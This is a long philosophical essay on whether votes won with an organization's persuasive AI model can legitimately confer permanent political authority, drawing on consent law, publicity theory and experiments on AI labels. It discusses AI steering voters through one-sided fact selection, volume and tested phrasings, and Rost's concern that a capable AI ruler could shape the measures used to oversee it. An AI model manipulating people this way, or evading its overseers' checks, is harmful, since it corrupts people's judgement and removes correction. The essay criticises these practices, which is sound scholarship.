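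The test in *Truth and Truthfulness* handles Boyle's law quite well. Pupils who find out why they believe the law have no reason to give it up, because it is hard to see why anyone would teach it if it were false. They can also check it by compressing some gas. It is easier to see why a state would teach that the present government is just even if that were false, and harder for pupils to check, so some of what states teach would fail the test. This seems right, but citizens also learn about their government from parents, opposition parties and their own dealings with it. In most countries, the state is only one of several causes of their acceptance of the government.

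The political theorist Lisa Disch raises a similar problem about democratic representation. Through their messages, politicians and parties help to create the preferences and groups they claim to represent. If elites partly shape all political preferences, it may seem arbitrary to discount the ones that the organization formed.

Disch still thinks some ways of forming preferences are better than others. She asks whether a system of representation encourages people to challenge what others say in their name, and a permanent charter does badly by that standard. A vote is also better evidence that a charter is acceptable when skilled opponents are trying to form people's preferences too, because an unacceptable charter is then less likely to pass. The objection shows that nobody can demand preferences free from influence, but it doesn't show that influence from a single persuader is equivalent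 to influence from several rivals.

A further objection is that the origin of a belief does not show that it is false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct if the room happens to be 20 degrees. Williams accepts this. According to the argument from circularity, the voters may be right about the charter, but their approval is still worthless as a justification, just as the stuck thermometer is useless for finding the temperature.

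Williams himself goes further in the 2002 book, where he argues that once people lose their reason to believe the system is just, they should conclude that it is unjust, because all they can then see is a better-off group exercising power over them. This puts the burden of proof on the powerful, which is reasonable for the charter because approval is permanent, whereas a country that rejects it can vote on another one later.

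### What people would otherwise have thought

Newey's main objection is that the principle depends on a question with no definite answer. Suppose a state indoctrinated a citizen when she was young. We can imagine her growing up without the indoctrination and rejecting the state, but we can also imagine her accepting it anyway. To say that the state produced her acceptance, we have to decide which of these imagined lives is relevant. Newey thinks people generally decide first whether they like a regime, and then whether its subjects would have accepted it freely. If we ask instead what a "reasonable" citizen would accept, we still have to argue about who is reasonable.

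Part of the question can be answered for a whole population, even without knowing how any particular citizen would have voted. Comparing the assistant's users with non-users gave an estimate of how the charter would have done without the assistant.

But the answer also depends on what replaces the assistant. Voters might have had no AI to consult, an assistant that explained both sides, or two rival assistants. The charter could pass in one of these cases and fail in another, and no experiment can show which comparison is right. Newey's objection therefore still applies, though in a weaker form.

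The test in *Truth and Truthfulness* rests on a different hypothetical question, and officials could partly try it out by showing voters the assistant's instructions and the records of their own conversations, then asking them again about the charter. Williams saw that almost any belief will pass if people assess the explanation using all their current beliefs, but that the test amounts to an outsider's opinion if they have to adopt the outsider's standards. He wanted people to start from their own beliefs and revise them through a series of questions about their situation. A society might do this over decades, but it is hard in the months before a vote.

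### A realist's standard

Williams called his approach political realism. He objected to theories that work out moral principles first and then apply them to politics, and he claimed that the basic legitimation demand arises from politics itself. Several writers have asked whether the critical theory principle is consistent with his realism.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, criticizes the principle that people's acceptance of power does not count if that power produced it. He argues that the principle is epistemic, meaning that it concerns how people ought to form beliefs, and that it does not reliably distinguish political rule from domination. Drawing on psychological research into social identity, he argues that people may accept a state because its power over others has become part of who they are. For example, citizens might support an empire because they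 are proud that it rules other countries. The principle would discount their support because the empire's power produced it, even though the empire coerces other people and not them. Aytac would revise the principle to exclude only acceptance that results from domination.

That revision could help the organization greatly. Aytac mostly uses a narrow idea of coercion, which covers violence, credible threats and other ways of imposing very heavy burdens. He still counts indoctrination as domination, and he notes that a state needs threats to make parents send their children to its schools. An assistant that people are free to switch off needs no such threats, so the approval it produces might count under the revised principle. This seems to be a reason to keep the broader principle, because a ruler who can produce approval without threats has even less need to govern acceptably than one who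 must use force.

Rossi, unlike Aytac, welcomes an epistemic standard. Critics can use it to assess people's belief in a ruler's legitimacy without first agreeing on a moral theory. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends Williams against the charge that he tacitly relies on moral claims. The dispute matters more to realists than to consent theorists. Locke did not try to keep morality out of politics, so he could accept the principle whether it is an epistemic or a moral standard.

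### When every fact is accurate

The principle is hardest to defend when a ruler's AI persuades people with accurate and relevant facts. This may be unusual. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that technical problems in training make it plausible that extremely persuasive systems will not be reliably truthful. But if the ruler's AI were truthful, it is not obvious why anyone should discount the votes it won.

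In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) finds nothing irrational about being persuaded this way. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments against higher taxes on the rich, and she becomes less confident that they should rise, she has responded to new evidence, and her judgement seems to be her own. If her vote is still poor evidence, it must be because of which facts she heard, who could supply them, or how many there were.

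Selection can make accurate facts uninformative. Suppose there are 40 important facts about the charter. If the charter is acceptable, 30 of them favour it, and if it is unacceptable, only 10 do. The assistant tells every voter ten accurate facts, all in favour. It could do this whether or not the charter was acceptable, so the ten facts do not help voters judge whether it is. Ten facts chosen at random would help, because about seven or eight would be favourable if the charter were acceptable and only two or three if it were not. The assistant's selection will mislead any voter who mistakes it for a random sample, even though every fact in it is accurate.

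Some facts are informative no matter how the assistant chose them. For example, it is useful to learn that the charter allows courts to overturn the organization's decisions, because many worse charters would not allow this. Selection also does less harm when someone else presents the facts the assistant left out, just as a judge can learn much more from hearing one-sided lawyers for both parties than from hearing only one of them.

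The selection of arguments matters most when only one side has a persuasive AI system. McKenna describes a "marketplace of arguments", where people rely on each other to come up with arguments on each side of a question. Discussion goes well when the arguments on offer are a fair sample of the good ones. An AI model will produce arguments for almost any conclusion. Very few companies can build a leading model, and even one with good intentions could leave some positions barely represented.

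Unequal resources, such as a larger campaign budget, don't usually invalidate an election. But in the earlier calculation, an equally good rival removed most of the assistant's gain. If the result depends on having no rival, the vote mainly reflects who had the AI, and we learn little from it about the charter's merits.

The sheer volume of AI persuasion is a weaker reason to discount approval. AI persuades largely by making many factual claims, and hearing more relevant facts should normally improve a voter's judgement. Volume does harm when it crowds out other arguments. McKenna expects this because AI can produce in minutes what would take people far longer, and the quantity can make up for lower quality. If a voter has two hours to consider the charter and the assistant uses 110 minutes, the other side gets ten minutes even if it has the better case.

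McKenna also considers John Stuart Mill's warning that someone who knows only one side of a case knows little even about that side. In a country where everyone learned about the charter from the same assistant, there might be nobody left who could explain the case against it. He is unsure about this, because it is hard to say step by step how a society would lose the ability to argue. He is more confident that any rules for fair persuasion would become political. People who distrust a vaccine will object to an AI campaign for it, however carefully the campaign follows the rules. Supporters and opponents of the charter would probably also disagree about which ten facts make a fair sample.

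### Power over a population

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, offer a reason for concern that applies even if no voter has a strong complaint. They discuss targeted advertising and the algorithms that choose what people see online. Some objections to these systems concern how a company treats each user. Structural objections concern the distribution of power, knowledge and resources that results from millions of these interactions. Benn and Lazar think these are more serious.

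Like Pham and colleagues, Benn and Lazar are concerned with influence that seldom changes any particular person's mind but can still decide a vote. They call it stochastic manipulation, and they think it wrongs each individual only slightly, partly because trying to manipulate someone with little chance of success is less disrespectful than doing so when success is certain. They are more troubled that a few companies control the "means of prediction", the data and models behind this influence, while everyone else has to guess how well it works.

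They compare the effect on public life to living among Cylons, human-looking robots from the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that a central controller can reprogram. Even a few Cylons would make it hard for people to trust each other's arguments. The charter's opponents might come to see the 52% as Cylons, even if the assistant had manipulated hardly anyone.

This concern remains even when the facts are accurate, since an organization that can move six voters in every hundred by telling the truth still has great power over the result. The structural argument is against inferring a right to rule from many individual agreements. It doesn't show that anyone's vote was invalid, because people can judge well in a country where power over opinion is badly distributed. Benn and Lazar hold that individual consent does little to legitimate this kind of power, because each person decides only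 about their own use of a service, while the resulting power affects everybody. They want political communities to decide together how to distribute it.

Charter voters are deciding a collective question, so their agreement should count for more than a click on a company's terms of use. But the organization can influence this decision too. If the country first held a separate vote on who should control persuasive AI, the organization could use the same assistant to influence that vote. Benn and Lazar have no easy solution. They think a central authority may be necessary, but they find giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives even less attractive than leaving it with the companies.

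### Owning the AI and benefiting from it

Suppose instead that a foreign company owns the assistant, which favours the charter because the text it learned from happened to praise government by technical experts. The organization had nothing to do with this. The argument from circularity then fails at its fourth premise, because the organization's power did not produce the approval. Williams warns in *Truth and Truthfulness* that we can't infer that the powerful caused a belief just because they benefit from it.

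The vote may still be poor evidence that the charter is acceptable. If the assistant would have praised an unacceptable charter just as warmly, a yes vote leaves our confidence at 51%, no matter who owns the assistant. It is less clear whether the vote could transfer authority. A manipulated voter may not have exercised her own judgement, but the organization did not manipulate her, and contract law often treats deception by a third party differently from deception by the other party.

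A government that does not own the assistant but can withdraw the company's licence might still get favourable answers without asking for them, much as US Steel got its way in Gary. The principle would then apply to the approval those answers produced.

An organization's own assistant might also favour it by accident. Williams meant his principle to cover unintended influence, whereas Aytac limits his discussion of state domination to cases traceable to a ruler's intentions. But an owner could not claim for long that the bias was accidental, because it can check what its assistant tells people and correct it. An owner can also go on producing approval for as long as it rules, whereas a ruler who benefits from someone else's assistant may lose that help whenever the company updates its model.

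## Tests of valid consent in medicine and contract law

Hospitals and courts often have to decide whether someone's consent is valid when the person who wanted it also influenced it. Their tests are more specific than most political theory, and some don't require a definition of manipulation. But they apply to patients and borrowers, whose decisions mainly affect themselves, while a vote on the charter affects everyone.

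### What a patient has to know

Medical consent is usually considered valid if the patient is capable of deciding, the doctor discloses the relevant facts, the patient understands them, and the decision is voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* summarizes these conditions as informed, voluntary and "decisionally-capacitated" consent. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a standard work on the subject, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp require only that a decision be substantially free of other people's control, so a doctor may still influence a patient by recommending an operation.

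British courts used to let doctors decide which risks to mention. The UK Supreme Court ended this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, and the birth left her son severely disabled. The obstetrician testified that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests.

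The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material can't be decided by its percentage likelihood alone. Doctors may withhold information if a patient doesn't want to know it, or if it would seriously harm her health, but not because she might choose badly. They also don't meet the duty by "bombarding" her with technical details she can't follow.

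The obstetrician's testimony counted against her because it showed both that the risk mattered and that disclosure would have changed the decision. An organization that tests its arguments on voters could produce similar evidence against itself. If its records showed that support fell whenever the assistant mentioned that nobody could repeal the charter, and that the assistant then stopped mentioning it, the organization could hardly claim that the fact was immaterial.

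Patients often misunderstand what doctors and researchers tell them. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* cites a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent requires people to understand everything that researchers must disclose, many of these patients did not validly consent. Gutmann Koch (2024) proposes changing the law to require doctors to make sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

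Millum and Bromwich think the requirement of understanding is mistaken. They imagine a researcher who tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and may have others that nobody knows about. In one version that is all she knows, and in another she also knows about risk C and hides it. The volunteer understands the same things in both versions, but his consent seems valid only in the first. The difference must therefore lie in what the researcher did, which was to control his decision by hiding risk C.

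On their view, a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the volunteer's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. The volunteer needs to understand only that she is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is agreeing to. Their example convincingly shows that disclosure matters independently of understanding. It is harder to accept that someone who mistakes an experiment for a proven treatment understands enough to agree to it.

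Millum and Bromwich hold that people need to know which rights they are giving up. For elections, this view is more practical than the stricter one, because many voters know little about the policies they vote for. But a charter granting permanent authority over a country might fail even this test, because a voter can understand that the charter covers everything without having any idea what she will have to accept in thirty years.

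The disclosure rule also depends on what people expect. People don't expect a campaign leaflet to include the case against its candidate, but they might well expect the assistant that warned them about their medicine's side effects to give both sides. If the assistant says it is campaigning for the charter, as in the original example, voters have less reason to expect a balanced account.

### Four grounds for undoing a contract

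Contract law normally holds adults to what they sign, but it recognizes several exceptions. Duress is pressure through illegitimate threats. Misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to agree. Undue influence is the misuse of one person's influence over another. Unconscionability covers grossly unfair terms that a stronger party gets by exploiting someone's serious weakness. The first three make an agreement less than fully voluntary, while unconscionability also concerns its terms.

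| Test | Political counterpart | What persuasive AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Adults can vote without proving their competence | Could reach capable voters when they are tired or frightened |
| Disclosure | Voters hear about the main risks and alternatives | Lets one source decide what most voters hear |
| Understanding | Voters know what they are approving | Can explain the proposal or bury it in claims |
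| No duress | A secret ballot without threats | Makes threats less necessary |
| No misrepresentation | Campaigns do not lie about the proposal | Spreads false claims in private, where opponents cannot answer them |
| No undue influence | Nobody misuses the voters' trust | Can build that trust through years of everyday help |
| No unconscionable terms | Constitutional limits on what a majority can give away | Might win support for terms that people would otherwise reject |

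A contract that fails one of these tests is usually voidable, meaning it stands until the victim cancels it. She may lose the right to cancel if she learns the truth and carries on with the contract. Voters who discovered after two years that the assistant had misled them could not cancel a permanent charter in this way.

### Trust and suspicious transactions

Undue influence is the closest of these doctrines to the problem of the charter, because it covers influence without threats or lies. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had got her signature through undue influence.

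Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, said that courts look at "how the intention was produced", a phrase from an 1807 judgment. Bernard Williams's critical theory principle raises the same question. Lord Nicholls asked whether it would be fair to treat the consent as an expression of the person's free will. He did not try to define this precisely, and concentrated on who has to prove what.

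Normally, anyone who alleges undue influence must prove it. This is difficult when the complainant trusted the other party, because he may have needed no threats or even arguments to get his way. Courts therefore allow an inference of undue influence if she proves that she trusted him with her affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. She will then normally win unless he produces evidence that he did not abuse her trust.

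Courts presume undue influence only when the transaction is suspicious. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume it whenever a child gives a parent a birthday present. A gift is suspicious when it is too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to explain. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father had persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his debts. Nobody had direct evidence that he had pressed them, but he did not come to court to explain himself, and the children won.

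Courts do not ordinarily require an explanation when a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, because the family may depend on the business. Independent advice can help show that the decision was her own. The House of Lords required a solicitor to meet the wife without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and make clear that the choice was hers. But the judges did not treat advice as conclusive, since someone can fully understand a gift and still make it under another person's influence.

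To avoid the cost of a second solicitor, the same one could also work for the husband unless this created a conflict of interest. This may be a reasonable compromise for everyday loans, but a country deciding on its permanent government could afford a separate adviser.

### Who would have to prove what

If a court applied this doctrine to the charter vote, opponents would first have to prove that voters trusted the assistant. They could show that large numbers of people regularly asked it what to think about public affairs and seldom checked the answers. Showing that people trusted it to book medical appointments would not be enough.

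Opponents would then have to show that the charter calls for an explanation. This seems easy, since people rarely give up the power to replace their rulers. The organization could answer that voters had ordinary motives, such as crop insurance and home care, and that many had supported the charter from the start. Those motives explain why people might want the organization to govern, but not why anyone would want it to govern permanently when a five-year charter could provide the same services.

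The organization would then have to show that it had used its influence fairly. It could produce the assistant's instructions, a fair sample of conversations, and evidence that voters had heard from independent advisers. Only the organization has most of this evidence, which is a good practical reason to put the burden on it. If it refused to release the records, a court could draw the same conclusion as it did about the absent father. The organization could still defeat the inference with good evidence of fair dealing, so shifting the burden would not decide the case.

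Opponents might not have to prove that anyone would otherwise have voted differently. *Undue Influence* (2002), a note on *Etridge*, mentions a later Court of Appeal decision that a complainant does not have to show that she would have refused without the influence. A similar test would partly avoid Newey's objection that nobody can say what a person would have thought without the influence.

The question comes up again when the court has to decide what to do about a whole election. One wife's guarantee can fail without affecting anyone else's, but the court can't identify the affected ballots in a secret vote. If it could discard them, the charter would lose its majority once they exceeded 4% of all votes cast, or about one in 13 of the votes in favour. If those voters would otherwise have voted against the charter, just over 2% would be enough to reverse the result. The court would therefore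 need at least a statistical estimate of how many voters were influenced, even without proof about any individual.

The charter's opponents would also differ from the wives in *Etridge*, who wanted to undo their own agreements. The opponents would be challenging other people's votes, and many of the voters the assistant influenced might be happy with the result.

### When someone else does the misleading

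In *Etridge*, the wives made their agreements with banks, but their husbands had allegedly misused their influence over them. Traditionally, a bank could enforce a wife's guarantee unless it knew of the husband's misconduct. An earlier House of Lords decision, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, extended this exception to cases where the bank ought to have known. A bank must therefore take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. It does not have to investigate the marriage, and if it obtains a solicitor's confirmation that she has had proper advice, it can normally rely on her signature.

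Bromwich and Millum (2018) argue in *Lies, Control, and Consent* that a lie invalidates consent when the liar uses it to control the decision. In one example, Yadira gets $50 from Dashawn by claiming to collect for refugee children. She plans to keep the money and knows he would refuse if she told him. In another example, Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known, but her consent is valid because Candace did not control her decision.

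Bromwich and Millum say that people other than the recipient can make consent involuntary, but in all their cases of deception the recipient is the liar. Their reasoning seems to cover lies by third parties too. Suppose a dealer knew about Stalin and lied to both women so that Courtney would take the skis. The dealer would have controlled Courtney's decision as surely as Yadira controlled Dashawn's, so Courtney's consent should fail even though Candace did nothing wrong. A third party's silence is different. In their work on medical research, they deny that consent fails merely because an acquaintance of the volunteer knows of a risk and doesn't mention it.

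Millum (2013) similarly argues that a third party's illegitimate threats can invalidate consent just as threats by the person receiving it can, but that this does not settle what an innocent recipient may do. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, discusses a case that limits this principle, in which a man who hires a bodyguard because someone else is threatening him still owes the bodyguard the fee. The threat gave him a reason to hire protection, but the person who made it was not trying to get the bodyguard hired.

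Suppose that a foreign company lied to voters to help the charter pass, without the organization's knowledge. On the extended version of Bromwich and Millum's view, the consent of the voters who changed their minds because of the lies would be invalid. Under the rule for banks, the charter would stand unless the organization should have known about the lies. But the law protects banks partly because they lend money in reliance on a signature and would stop lending without that protection. An organization that has only just won a vote has given up nothing comparable, so it has a weaker claim to keep a result obtained through someone else's lies.

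If any lie by an outsider invalidated a vote, anyone could cancel an election by lying on behalf of the side that was going to win. It seems better to hold the vote again only if there is evidence that the lies probably decided the result.

The public may not require consent to be free of deception. Sommers found that people tend to regard agreement obtained by deception as consent, including agreement to surgery and contracts. A vote won through lies might therefore keep much of its perceived legitimacy after the lies came out.

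### Where the comparison fails

A patient who distrusts her surgeon can refuse the operation, whatever other patients decide. But a voter who sees through the assistant's influence still has to live under the charter if enough other voters are swayed by it. This seems to be a reason for stricter tests of consent in politics than in medicine, because the influence harms even people who resisted it.

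Refusal also has different consequences in the two cases. The wife who refuses to sign keeps her house free of her husband's debts, but a country that rejects the charter remains under its existing government, to which many people may never have agreed either. Nobody can choose to have no government. If a court annuls the vote, it shows only that the organization lacks valid consent, not that the existing government has it.

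The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, also gives participants the right to withdraw consent at any time without reprisal. By this standard, even a fully informed vote could not justify making the charter permanent.

Finally, a solicitor usually knows more about guarantees than the husband does, whereas a human adviser might not understand the assistant's methods as well as the assistant does. The adviser could still explain the charter, but would find it much harder to tell whether the assistant had improperly influenced a voter. Solicitors face a similar problem with husbands. Lord Nicholls thought solicitors were not equipped to investigate undue influence usefully, and he asked them only to make sure that the wife understood the risk.

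### When the ruled cannot follow the ruler

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that political theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly equal understanding. John Rawls required governments to give reasons that citizens could accept, and citizens can judge those reasons only if they understand them. Philip Pettit required that citizens be able to contest the power that rules them. Even on Joseph Raz's service conception, people need to judge whether an authority has served them well. Rost thinks all three requirements would be difficult to meet under a superintelligent ruler.

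He compares a superintelligent ruler with a central bank. Legislators do not understand everything the bank does, but they can see whether inflation is on target, and they can replace the bank's leaders or question them with help from economists. These checks still work if the bank's reasoning is obscure. Every check on a superintelligent ruler would depend on people's ability to evaluate something far more intelligent than they are, so the checks would weaken together.

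This is the most useful part of his argument, but medicine suggests that his assumption is too strong. Few patients can follow everything their surgeon knows, and we still accept their consent. They can get a second opinion from someone who does understand and has no stake in the operation. Consent may therefore require such an adviser for the weaker party rather than equality between the parties. A rival AI system might fill that role, although voters would need a reason to trust it. Rost grants that several systems checking each other could change parts of his analysis.

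Rost also considers the objection that his argument is circular, since he defines the ruler as far beyond human understanding and then applies standards that require understanding. He replies that his framework gives mixed results for existing institutions such as courts and central banks, so it isn't rigged against every ruler. This answers only part of the objection, because humans can understand all of those institutions reasonably well. Rost discloses that he directs an organization that studies this kind of inequality.

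His distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility helps to classify what voters can't see under the charter. Reasoning is opaque if people cannot see it but could follow it if they did, as when a company keeps secret how its tool for assessing criminals works. It is incomprehensible if nobody could follow it even with full access. The assistant's arguments are in ordinary language, and a court could order the organization to publish the assistant's instructions. Most of what voters can't see is therefore opaque, though why a particular wording works on a particular person may be incomprehensible. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, which also suggests that the gap in persuasion is still bounded.

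The gap could widen once the charter was in force. Rost warns that a sufficiently capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. A patient can usually tell whether an operation has relieved her pain, but citizens judging whether the organization had governed well might have to rely on figures its own systems had collected.

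## Whether open and disclosed influence is legitimate

The assistant in the charter vote tells every voter who runs it and which result it promotes. Philosophers call the requirement that a form of influence could be openly admitted to the people it affects the publicity condition. It rules out some dishonest methods, but a sufficiently powerful organization could meet it and still control the result. So a ruler who is open about influencing voters may not be entitled to their approval, even if a patient's consent to surgery is valid because the surgeon told the truth.

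### From Kant to nudges

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a state that promises to aid an ally but reserves the right to break any promise that endangers its own survival. If it announced this policy, other states would refuse to ally with it. Kant took the need for secrecy as a sign that the policy is unjust.

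The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that hardly makes the raid unjust. One could reply that the police can openly admit to a general policy of raiding without warning, but then the verdict depends on how broadly we describe the policy. For example, "We inform voters about the charter" and "We tell each voter whatever is most likely to get a yes" could describe the same conversations, but voters would easily accept the first description and might be put off by the second.

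Kant meant his publicity test only to identify unjust policies, so passing it does not show that a policy is just. He observed that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. An organization with the only persuasive AI might likewise publish its whole strategy and still succeed.

John Rawls sets a stricter standard, under which citizens know the principles that govern their institutions, know that others know them too, and can check whether people comply. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objects that some valid principles can't be checked. A couple can owe each other a fair division of housework even though nobody can verify how badly the husband's back hurts, so they have to rely on good faith. That seems right for a marriage, but voters have much less reason to rely on the good faith of an organization that wants permanent power over them.

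In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein use Rawls's publicity principle to defend nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented without removing any options, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Their version of the principle bans a government from choosing a policy that it would not be able or willing to defend to its citizens. They say that exposure of such a policy would be embarrassing and, more importantly, that a government with such a policy treats its citizens as tools.

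Thaler and Sunstein's test, which asks whether a government is willing to defend a nudge publicly, is weaker than Rawls's condition, because a government can be willing to defend a nudge that nobody hears about. They also rely on people's freedom to opt out, which *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* describes as a "safety valve" against officials who nudge badly. Voters have no such protection under a permanent charter, because they cannot opt out of it the way a worker can leave a pension plan.

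### Admissible, admitted and understood

These writers conflate three demands on an influence: that it could be admitted, that someone does admit it, and that the people it targets understand it well enough to resist it.

A canteen that puts fruit at eye level could tell customers why, and few would mind, but canteens seldom do. Sunstein (2018) says in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges are generally transparent. But customers can see the fruit without knowing that someone put it there to change what they eat.

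The charter's assistant admits its influence. Suppose it also tells voters that it has tested thousands of phrasings and picks the one most likely to persuade each of them. A voter who hears this knows that she should discount something, but she doesn't know what, because she still can't tell why the word "security" persuaded her or which of her doubts the assistant avoided.

For consent, the most important requirement is that people understand the influence, because disclosure that doesn't help them resist it leaves the influencer in control. But we can't require complete understanding, since few people could explain why a good speech moved them, and we don't discount their votes for that. A more reasonable standard is that voters know enough to look for what they haven't heard, and have other sources to check.

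### Influence for good ends

Governments often shape opinion openly and for good reasons. A health ministry that said nothing about smoking would leave the subject to tobacco companies. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick also defended secrecy. He thought that some lies do more good than harm, but that if everyone recognized them as permissible, people would become more willing to lie in general. He concluded that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Officials convinced that the charter would save lives could use the same reasoning to justify letting the assistant win votes covertly.

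The main objection is again the argument from circularity, that a government that produces its citizens' approval corrupts the judgement that is supposed to authorize it. *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) gives a practical argument that democracy is far better than even well-intentioned technocracy at finding out people's real interests, and better at defending them when officials do not mean well.

Suppose a ministry wants to build a dam, and its chatbot persuades the farmers downstream to vote for it. They would otherwise have voted against it because they depend on the spring flood to water their fields. The ministry meant well, but by changing their votes it removed the evidence that could have shown the dam was a mistake.

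The objection has less force against an anti-smoking campaign. Smokers who dislike it can still vote the government out, and the campaign does not ask them to approve the government's power. The charter campaign does ask for that approval, and nobody can reverse the result if it succeeds.

A harder case is a party that is about to win an election and plans to abolish all later ones. If the government could stop it only by covert persuasion, perhaps it should. The government's justification would then be the harm it prevented, which is the kind of reason Hume accepted for obeying a government. But it could not also present the election result as the people's consent, because its covert persuasion would have compromised the vote.

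### What an AI label changes

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether people discount a message when they know AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

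On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label changed this by about 0.1 points, and given the margin of error, the label is unlikely to have reduced it by more than about 1.7 points. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief does not explain why the label made so little difference.

The researchers chose policies that few people had strong views on, which should have made any effect of the labels easier to detect. But they corrected the AI's factual errors and described it as an expert, and both choices may have reduced the effect of the AI label. Even without a label, 31% of readers guessed that AI was the author. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

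Other evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But Gallegos and colleagues cite research showing that how persuasive people find an argument does not always match how far it changes their views. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a study of 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an AI model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking with a human.

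Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked a different question, which was what people think of the practice. In early 2026 they had 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain name a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact them. The description varied in whether a person or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants then answered on seven-point scales:

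| Judgement | Effect of a persuasive aim (US / UK) | Effect of using AI (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to their freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

Using AI made people find the outreach less acceptable and trust the organization behind it less, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to take part. Among Americans, the effect of a persuasive aim on willingness was also too small to distinguish from chance.

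These results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured whether a message changed people's views of a policy. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured people's views of the sender and its methods. A person can resent hearing from a campaign's chatbot and still find its facts convincing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants also judged only a description of a conversation, in which an opponent contacted them about an issue they cared about. Gallegos and colleagues' participants read actual labelled messages, but they had weaker views to defend and no opposing campaign had contacted them. Neither experiment measured both reactions in the same people, so we don't know how often they occur together.

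If both reactions carried over to the charter vote, disclosure would make the organization seem somewhat less legitimate but lose it few votes. The organization would then have a reason not to disclose its use of AI, and a label would protect voters less than opponents had hoped. The penalty for using AI also tended to be larger when the outreach was meant only to inform, so a campaign that sincerely offered balanced information through a chatbot might lose more goodwill by admitting it than an openly partisan campaign would.

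### What the law requires

The European Union has the most developed rules. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An assistant that selects accurate facts might not be using a banned technique. Even if it were, a court would have to decide whether it is a significant harm to vote for a charter one would otherwise have rejected.

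Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Those who use AI to write published text on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed many of the Act's other duties. Before that amendment was final, Tech Jack Solutions reported that the chatbot duty would still start in August and that a duty concerning synthetic content would start on 2 December.

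The charter's assistant could comply with Article 50 without telling voters anything useful. People who have used it for years already know that it is AI. The notice is due by the first interaction, which could be long before anyone proposed a charter, and it does not have to mention a political aim. The duty to label published text probably does not cover private conversations. According to the European Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement but has no control over whether the agency uses AI does not count as a user of the system, so the duty to label falls on the agency.

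According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, which might seem small compared with the value of permanent authority over a country.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to what voters need. It requires each political advertisement to carry a label identifying its sponsor and the vote it concerns. These rules suit easily recognized advertisements, but they are harder to apply to an assistant that brings up the charter while answering a question about hospitals. They also do not require a sponsor to publish the assistant's instructions.

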